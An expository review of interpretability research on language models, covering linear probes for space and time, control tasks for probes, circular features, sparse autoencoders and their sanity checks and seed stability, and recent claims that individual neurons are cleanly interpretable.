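Modern interest in directions dates to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found approximate relationships between word vectors, such as king − queen ≈ man − woman. The pattern is less consistent than the famous examples suggest. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on analogy questions but less than 30 per cent on a larger and more varied benchmark. The original test was also made easier by excluding the words in the question as possible answers, which Zhang and McCoy allow.

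In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models place names from three datasets, which covered about 39,600 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 19,800 in New York City. They recorded the activation at the last token of each name, trained ridge regressions on these activations to predict latitude and longitude, and tested them on places left out of training. They did the same for the dates of historical figures' deaths, of songs, films and books, and of newspaper headlines.

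They measured accuracy with R², the share of variation that the predictions explain. The largest model reached 0.91 for world places, 0.84 for historical figures and 0.89 for songs, films and books. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher in larger models. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden neurons barely improved on the linear one, which is their main evidence that the coordinates are linear in the activations.

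Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a map that the model didn't have. If the model represented only which country each place is in, with one direction per country, the probe could use its training labels to assign each direction the coordinates of its country. It would then put every place near the middle of the right country, using geography that came entirely from the labels.

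To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the fraction of other places whose predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and they could not rule out a hierarchy of membership features that crosses national borders.

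Place names also give away a good deal by themselves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates from nothing but short runs of letters in each name. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset originally carried a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark kept in forms like "Iowa's Dallas County", so the letters can be very informative. Garg treats the resulting score as a floor. What counts is the share of the remaining gap that a probe closes:

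(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

with the ceiling set here to a perfect score of 1. The table combines Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on the 70-billion-parameter model with Garg's floors.

| Places | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Letters of the name alone | Share of gap closed by the linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 77% |
| United States | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 75% |
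| New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 4% |

The world and national maps survive comfortably. The New York result does not, since 0.36 lies inside the floor's margin of error.

Newer studies broadly confirm that models encode this information, but find that its structure is more complicated. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds it in current embedding models, including some available only through a paid API. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reexamines the 2023 data and finds that several different functions of a song's or film's release date can each be read linearly from Llama 2. The dates therefore trace a curve through several dimensions, and the timeline found in 2023 is one projection of that curve.

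People write about where places are, so these maps are strong evidence that a network organises information from its training text. They are much weaker evidence that a network trained without human text would learn the same coordinates.

### When the probe does the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of a task a flexible probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog", for example, was always tag 17. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

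Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra tenth of a point on the real task means very little. Reducing the nonlinear probe to ten hidden neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

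The correction can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent). But selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first.

A weakness of this method is that the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and it scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the probe may not be solely responsible for learning the random labels.

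Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

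### Reading a correlate

Random labels can reveal memorisation, but they can't show whether a probe is detecting a different property that correlates with the one of interest. Nabi's probe for separating maths from factual questions passed the random-label control, with accuracy falling to 49 per cent, about chance. But a classifier that used only which words appeared in each question was right 96 per cent of the time, so the probe's direction may track the vocabulary of maths problems and have little to do with reasoning.

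Garg found the same in published probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and a classifier that used only word sequences from the conversation scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes. Garg notes that the scores therefore can't show whether the model represents its user.

A baseline like this is only as good as the researcher's guess about the correlate, and no text baseline would distinguish whether the diamond is in the SmartVault from whether a person believes it is. Intervening on the model helps in part. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark set one date-sensitive neuron to various values and found that the predicted decade of a song changed, which shows that the model uses the neuron. But a model could also use its prediction of what a person believes, so showing that it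 uses a representation doesn't settle which of the two is represented.

### Concepts that no single direction captures

The days of the week form a cycle, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. A line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, but a circle keeps them adjacent. Each day's position on the circle has two coordinates, cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), where k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so the second is needed to distinguish them.

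In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered the entries of learned dictionaries, without using labels, and found circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible by this definition, but a feature made up of latitude and longitude might not be.

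They then tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". The models answered 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and 125 and 143 of the 144 month questions. In the early layers, moving the activation to another day's point on the circle, with everything else set to its average, changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, which is about chance, so finding circles in a model's activations does not show that the model can calculate with them.

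*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) casts doubt on whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Tuesday, as if positions between days represented times of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but phrases about the weather moved the activation about as far. When they pushed activations halfway to the next day, the model's prediction of a train's departure time moved by about a minute. An equally large push in a direction off the circle moved it by one to two hours.

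They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. They also cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama answers calendar questions using ordinary base-ten addition. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour may well be represented differently.

Circular features are a mild exception. Engels and colleagues note that the weekday feature still lies in a two-dimensional subspace of the activation space, so a linear probe can read it with two lists of coefficients instead of one. The feature refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that every feature lies in a linear subspace.

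Lee and colleagues list cases that are harder for linear methods. One kind of recurrent network stores a token's position in nested shells, encoded by distance from the centre rather than by direction. Some relations have no good linear map even though the model gets the facts right. For example, a linear function can map the activation for a country to the one for its capital, but not the activation for a company to the one for its chief executive. Merullo and colleagues found that such maps tend to appear for relations whose two sides often occur together in the training text. This is only a correlation so far, but if frequent co-occurrence causes the maps to form, linear methods will work best on the facts people write about most and less well on facts that rarely appear in text, such as a hidden theft.

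### What the labels decide

A probe can only find the quantity its labels specify, and its success does not show that this quantity is one of the model's own variables. For example, if one weight vector reads latitude and another reads longitude, the first plus twice the second reads latitude plus twice longitude just as accurately. People would not normally call that sum a concept, but the probe's score gives no reason to prefer latitude or longitude to it.

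Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that their probes were partly translating in this way. From the misplaced countries, they inferred that the probe had memorised the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones. They guessed that the model locates a place by combining nearby reference points at several scales, more like a mesh than a grid of latitude and longitude. If so, the probe's success shows that the human description can be derived from the model's with little computation, as a direct translator requires. It does not show what else the mesh contains. A researcher whose only labels are coordinates cannot probe for anything else, but could look with a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels.

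## Sparse autoencoders and their controls

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder choose the layer, the length of the list of directions and roughly how many entries can be active at once, but they don't choose which concepts go on the list. If a familiar concept appears there, their labels can't explain why. The list might also include a concept that nobody thought to label, such as an unfamiliar way of tampering with the SmartVault's camera.

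Researchers turned to dictionary learning because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, one for each concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that superposition helps only if each concept is rarely active, because overlapping directions interfere with one another.

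### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder takes an activation h and calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the directions, usually scaled to length 1. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

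‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three features. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and both constants b are zero. The calculation for the activation (−1.8, 2.4) goes as follows.

| Feature | Direction | Score before ReLU | Strength |
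| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | (1, 0) | −1.8 | 0 |
| Legal text | (−0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 3 |
| Computer code | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.84 | 0 |

The decoder returns 3 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.8, 2.4), so one feature reconstructs the activation perfectly, even though each neuron contributes to more than one feature. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.3. A strength of 2.95 would reduce the loss to 0.0025 + 0.295 = 0.2975, so the penalty makes features look a little weaker than they are. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k highest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

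If the text is both French and legal, with each feature at strength 3, the activation is (1.2, 2.4), and this encoder gives both features a strength of only 1.2. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so their directions can overlap much less, but the method still relies on only a few features being active at a time.

### From thousands of features to millions

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind most language models. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Arabic script. Switching on the Arabic feature made the model write Arabic. They also reported that features from different models were more similar to one another than to their own models' neurons. Features tended to split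 as the number of features increased. For example, a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, became three.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Many of the features were highly abstract. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) picked out features for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and an empathetic "yeah, me too".

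Researchers use language models to describe features and score the descriptions, because people can't read through millions of features. They collect the passages where a feature is most active and have a language model write a short description of what the passages share. To score the description, they give it to a language model along with some new passages. In simulation scoring, the model predicts the feature's strength at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. Detection takes less compute because the model only picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the model predicts whether the highlighting matches the feature.

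A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the description can still be imprecise. If the passages where the feature is inactive are chosen at random, "legal text" may score well for a feature that responds only to Supreme Court citations, because most random passages aren't legal text.

### Dictionaries of untrained networks

A high score also doesn't mean that the network learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on the ordinary models and on three kinds of untrained network:

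- Pythia as it was before its first training step.
- Pythia with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings left in place. Embeddings are the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred. They sampled 100 features from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them.

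For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and untrained networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. A sample of well-described features from one of these dictionaries is therefore not reliable evidence that the network has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Words are sparse, in that any particular word is absent from most passages. Multiplying by a random matrix W preserves this structure, because W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …, which is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths z₁, z₂, …. In their simulations, small random networks also seemed to make some data sparser. They don't establish whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in transformers.

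The result has exceptions. Untrained networks scored relatively poorly at the smallest sizes, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way words are. The problem may therefore be worst for language, where the possibility of copying already weakens the case for human-like concepts.

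They also found a measure that did separate the networks. For each feature, they calculated how its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of the activity that falls on token v. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but not of the untrained ones, whose features mostly stuck to one or a few tokens. High entropy is not enough to make a feature abstract, though. The control with random token vectors had high entropy throughout, and its features were unreadable.

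Many features in trained models are also fairly shallow. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes dictionaries as valuable for studying worrying behaviour but calls many features "boring" because they concern syntax or particular tokens. To address this, Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the dictionary. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9, the strongest features of an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the dictionary trained on averages had a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model chose the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with averaged features and 95 per cent with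 ordinary ones. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised the dictionary instead. They first made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK, a close variant that applies TopK's limit across a batch of activations, recovered three of the 3,200.

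They then made some directions much more common than others, as they are in real models. All four kinds of autoencoder now explained 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. So a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

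On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they compared ordinary dictionaries with partly random ones. In a frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values. In a frozen encoder, the part that determines which inputs a feature responds to stays random. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table gives results for BatchTopK. Probing measures how accurately text can be classified from a single feature, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

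| Dictionary | Variation explained | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen features averaged 0.88 in automatic scoring, compared with 0.90 for the trained features. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7.

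Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained dictionaries, which slightly overstates their results. Trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. But most of the score doesn't depend on full training. Probing accuracy is 0.22 above chance for the trained dictionary and 0.19 above chance for the frozen decoder.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a new, perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature's similarity to a real concept can be roughly 30 times what chance would produce. The fully frozen versions are the better test, and they do noticeably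 worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict against the method.

Results from image networks raise similar doubts about the scores. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of image network, dataset and type of autoencoder. One model captioned each of 16 squares cut from every image. Another model used the captions to name each feature and predict how active it would be in squares from other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders explained 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations. Shuffling the captions in one setup reduced the correlation from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the captions did contain relevant information.

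The scores agreed moderately with those of people doing the same task (a correlation of 0.62, with a wide margin of error), but not with another measure designed to test whether a feature has a single meaning. The two measures could therefore favor different dictionaries. Features with low scores may still be readable, because captions lose visual detail that a person might have used.

### Sparse features against ordinary probes

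If dictionary features are close to a model's own concepts, they should make it easier to learn a new classification from limited data, because a probe would need only a few of them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they used held-out data to choose the best of five ordinary probing methods, then checked whether adding sparse probes to the options improved the final result.

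With plenty of data, the sparse probe was selected on 14 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. It didn't help when there were few examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. With mislabelled examples, the held-out data would also be unreliable, so the comparison was directly between a sparse probe and ordinary logistic regression. The sparse probe again did no better.

The most relevant test for ELK used eight datasets in which the test examples differed from the training examples, much as tampered scenes in the SmartVault would differ from easy ones. Ordinary probes generally held up better than sparse probes, which use the dictionary's features. In one case, a sparse probe trained to detect the phrase "living room" was tested in another language. The dictionary had a feature for mentions of living rooms, but the probe also relied on one for scientific equipment.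 Keeping only the feature with the most relevant description improved the probe slightly, so the descriptions helped to find a fault.

All 113 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks use concepts that people had already labelled, which is where ordinary probes are strongest. The results are evidence against the claim that sparse features detect such concepts more reliably than ordinary probes, but they don't show whether sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

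### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. If a network has one true list of features, changing the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries with different seeds on the same activations in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the Pythia features still appeared in only one dictionary.

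Some of the features not shared between runs were still readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865. Any single dictionary therefore omits readable features that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Roughly half of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. The unstable features were more often about word fragments or punctuation, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less. They also tended to lie in the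 same region of activation space across runs, which suggests that different runs divide up a shared region differently. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Feature stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than automatic scoring does. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, some features still received high scores for their descriptions, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Both networks processed text, so the text alone can't explain the trained network's stable features. They also pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly retrained the result. The resulting dictionary was more stable, reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and remained competitive on standard benchmarks. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes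 another way to make features more stable.

Standard benchmarks can miss differences in the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million, but reconstruction and several other scores changed little.

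Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most optimistic reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a fixed stock, and prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary recovers the most common atoms first and adds rarer ones as it grows. By analogy, someone who saw a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair, but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own. Separate words describe a wide range of scenes more efficiently.

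They tested the theory on two models that turn passages of text into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 reappeared in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was usually close to zero and never more than 15 per cent. The largest dictionaries contained both broad and narrow features, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. A broad feature sometimes disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. This did not happen when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest.

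These results are compatible with the differences between seeds if runs agree on common features and vary on rare ones, as Korznikov and colleagues saw in their artificial data. This variation on rare features is a problem for the SmartVault, where the most important concept may be a rare kind of tampering, which would be among the last to get its own dictionary entry. Researchers could train the dictionary on more scenes of tampering, but only of kinds they know how to stage.

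### What a list of readable features shows

A list of readable features shows only that short descriptions can predict when certain directions are active. This is weak evidence about what a network has learned, since an untrained network can produce a similar list. A feature is much better evidence if it reappears across seeds, responds to more than a few particular words, and has no counterpart in an untrained network given the same text.

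Even a long list of such features would reveal little about ontology mismatch, because the list includes only features that someone can describe. The description of a feature for a concept that people lack would probably score low, as it would for a badly learned feature. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 on a test where guessing gives about 0.5. The scores can't distinguish meaningless features from those that the describing model could not describe.

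## How much of a language model's activity can be read

A model could have thousands of readable features and still do most of its work elsewhere. How much of it people can read depends on what they count:

- Share of units named: the fraction of neurons or features that have an accurate description.
- Share of variance explained: how much of the variation in a layer's activations a readable account reproduces.
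- Share of behaviour predicted: how closely the model's outputs stay the same when it runs on the readable part alone.

The share of a layer's variance that an account explains can differ greatly from the share of the model's behaviour it predicts. Suppose a layer's activation is the sum of two independent parts, one with a variance of 99 and one with a variance of 1, and later layers use only the small part. An account of the large part explains 99 per cent of the variance but none of the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for knowledge concern facts that help a model lower its loss, so the share of behaviour predicted is the most relevant measure for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

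### Running a model on its reconstruction

The fraction of variance explained is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over a body of text. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B scored 0.85, so it missed 15 per cent of the variance. The other 85 per cent includes the contribution of features that nobody has described.

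To measure how much the missing part affects the model's predictions, researchers replace h with ĥ, run the remaining layers, and compare the new predictions with the original ones. A common measure of the difference is the KL divergence, Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the original and new probabilities of token v. It is zero if the predictions are the same. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23.

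An MLP block is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to reproduce the block's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used both measures to compare transcoders for Gemma 3 4B with a much simpler replacement, which keeps only the block's most active neurons at each token.

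At first the simple replacement did worse than always guessing the average output. They then trained a single linear map to correct it, which brought its KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although it still explained much less of the variance. Further corrections raised the variance explained without improving the KL divergence, so some of what a transcoder reproduces seems to make no difference to the model's predictions. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the linear map was trained directly to lower the KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct outputs.

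### Neurons with one job

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers had mostly misread the evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Goodfire sells interpretability products, and OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

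The best-known puzzling neuron was in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since adopted for other reasons. In the retrained network, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

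Cammarata thinks most of the remaining oddities arise because the range of things a neuron detects expands during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that the network had combined unrelated things in one neuron.

The estimates for language models count poles instead of whole neurons. In most current models, each neuron computes two numbers from its input, a gate g and a value u, and its activation is

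a = σ(g) × u,

where σ is a function that stays near zero when g is strongly negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the model's running state, where w is a fixed vector. If σ(g) is 2 and u is 3, the neuron adds 6w. If u is −3, it subtracts 6w. Each sign is a pole. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that the two poles of a strongly active neuron respond to roughly perpendicular input directions, so they can have unrelated jobs.

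In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent reflects newer models, better tools and a different unit. The 90 per cent figure counts poles, so a neuron with one function for each sign counts as two clean poles. If the clarity of each pole were independent of the other, 81 per cent of neurons would have two clean poles.

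The count also depends on how weak an activation can be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It responds to one concept if only strong activations count, and perhaps three otherwise. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the percentages as a rough guide. When only strong activations were counted, about 97 per cent of the neurons in smaller samples were not arbitrary mixtures. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar dependence in Gemma 3 4B, using a test of how easily a judge can tell different units' passages apart. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations but noticeably worse across the full range.

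Wilam (2026) points out in *Calibrated concept profiles* that a threshold means little without a unit, because an activation of 0.5 may be large for one neuron and negligible for another. Wilam therefore measures each neuron's response against how much that neuron varies on ordinary input. Even then, how researchers group the ordinary input changes which neurons they pick out for a concept.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

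In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They traced the contexts in which a neuron fires and its effect in each. Most neurons had only one combination of context and effect, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), and automatically written descriptions could predict when neurons would fire. Heap and colleagues found that even untrained networks can contain units with good descriptions, so tests of what neurons do matter more here than the number of good descriptions.

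Tigges and colleagues tested sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (about 7.8 per cent) and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

The average loss can rise only slightly even when a model does much worse on a few tokens. If the original loss were 2 (in natural-log units) per token, a rise of 2.9 per cent would be 0.058. That could be a slight deterioration everywhere, or the correct continuation could have become about 330 times less likely for one token in a hundred, with no change for the rest. A concept that matters only for rare events, such as an unusual theft from the SmartVault, might therefore be lost with little effect on the average.

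The anonymously published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number needed rose about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite.

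Reading the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token would take a person more than three days at one per second. AI systems could read them faster, and many might be redundant. Still, the problem resembles Christiano and colleagues' concern that a translator might have to consult so many parts of a large predictor that even quick look-ups add up to a lot of computation. The result concerns only how many neurons the predictions depend on. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main function.

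The 7.8 per cent figure also excludes a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12 per cent for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this was also true of the model that Goodfire used.

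### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

Learned dictionaries contain many of the neurons they were meant to replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, these neuron features made up 5.9 per cent of the dictionary but 57.9 per cent of all feature activations. In the late layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, they made up 37.1 per cent of the dictionary and 82.8 per cent of activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

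Neuron features are also more reproducible than other features. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, roughly 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with only about 2,200 of the other 24,000 or so. This may partly explain why dictionaries trained from different seeds agree on only some of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest dictionary had a million features, of which 22,000 recurred across seeds. Fewer than half of those were neuron features, which doesn't support their claim that only neuron features recur.

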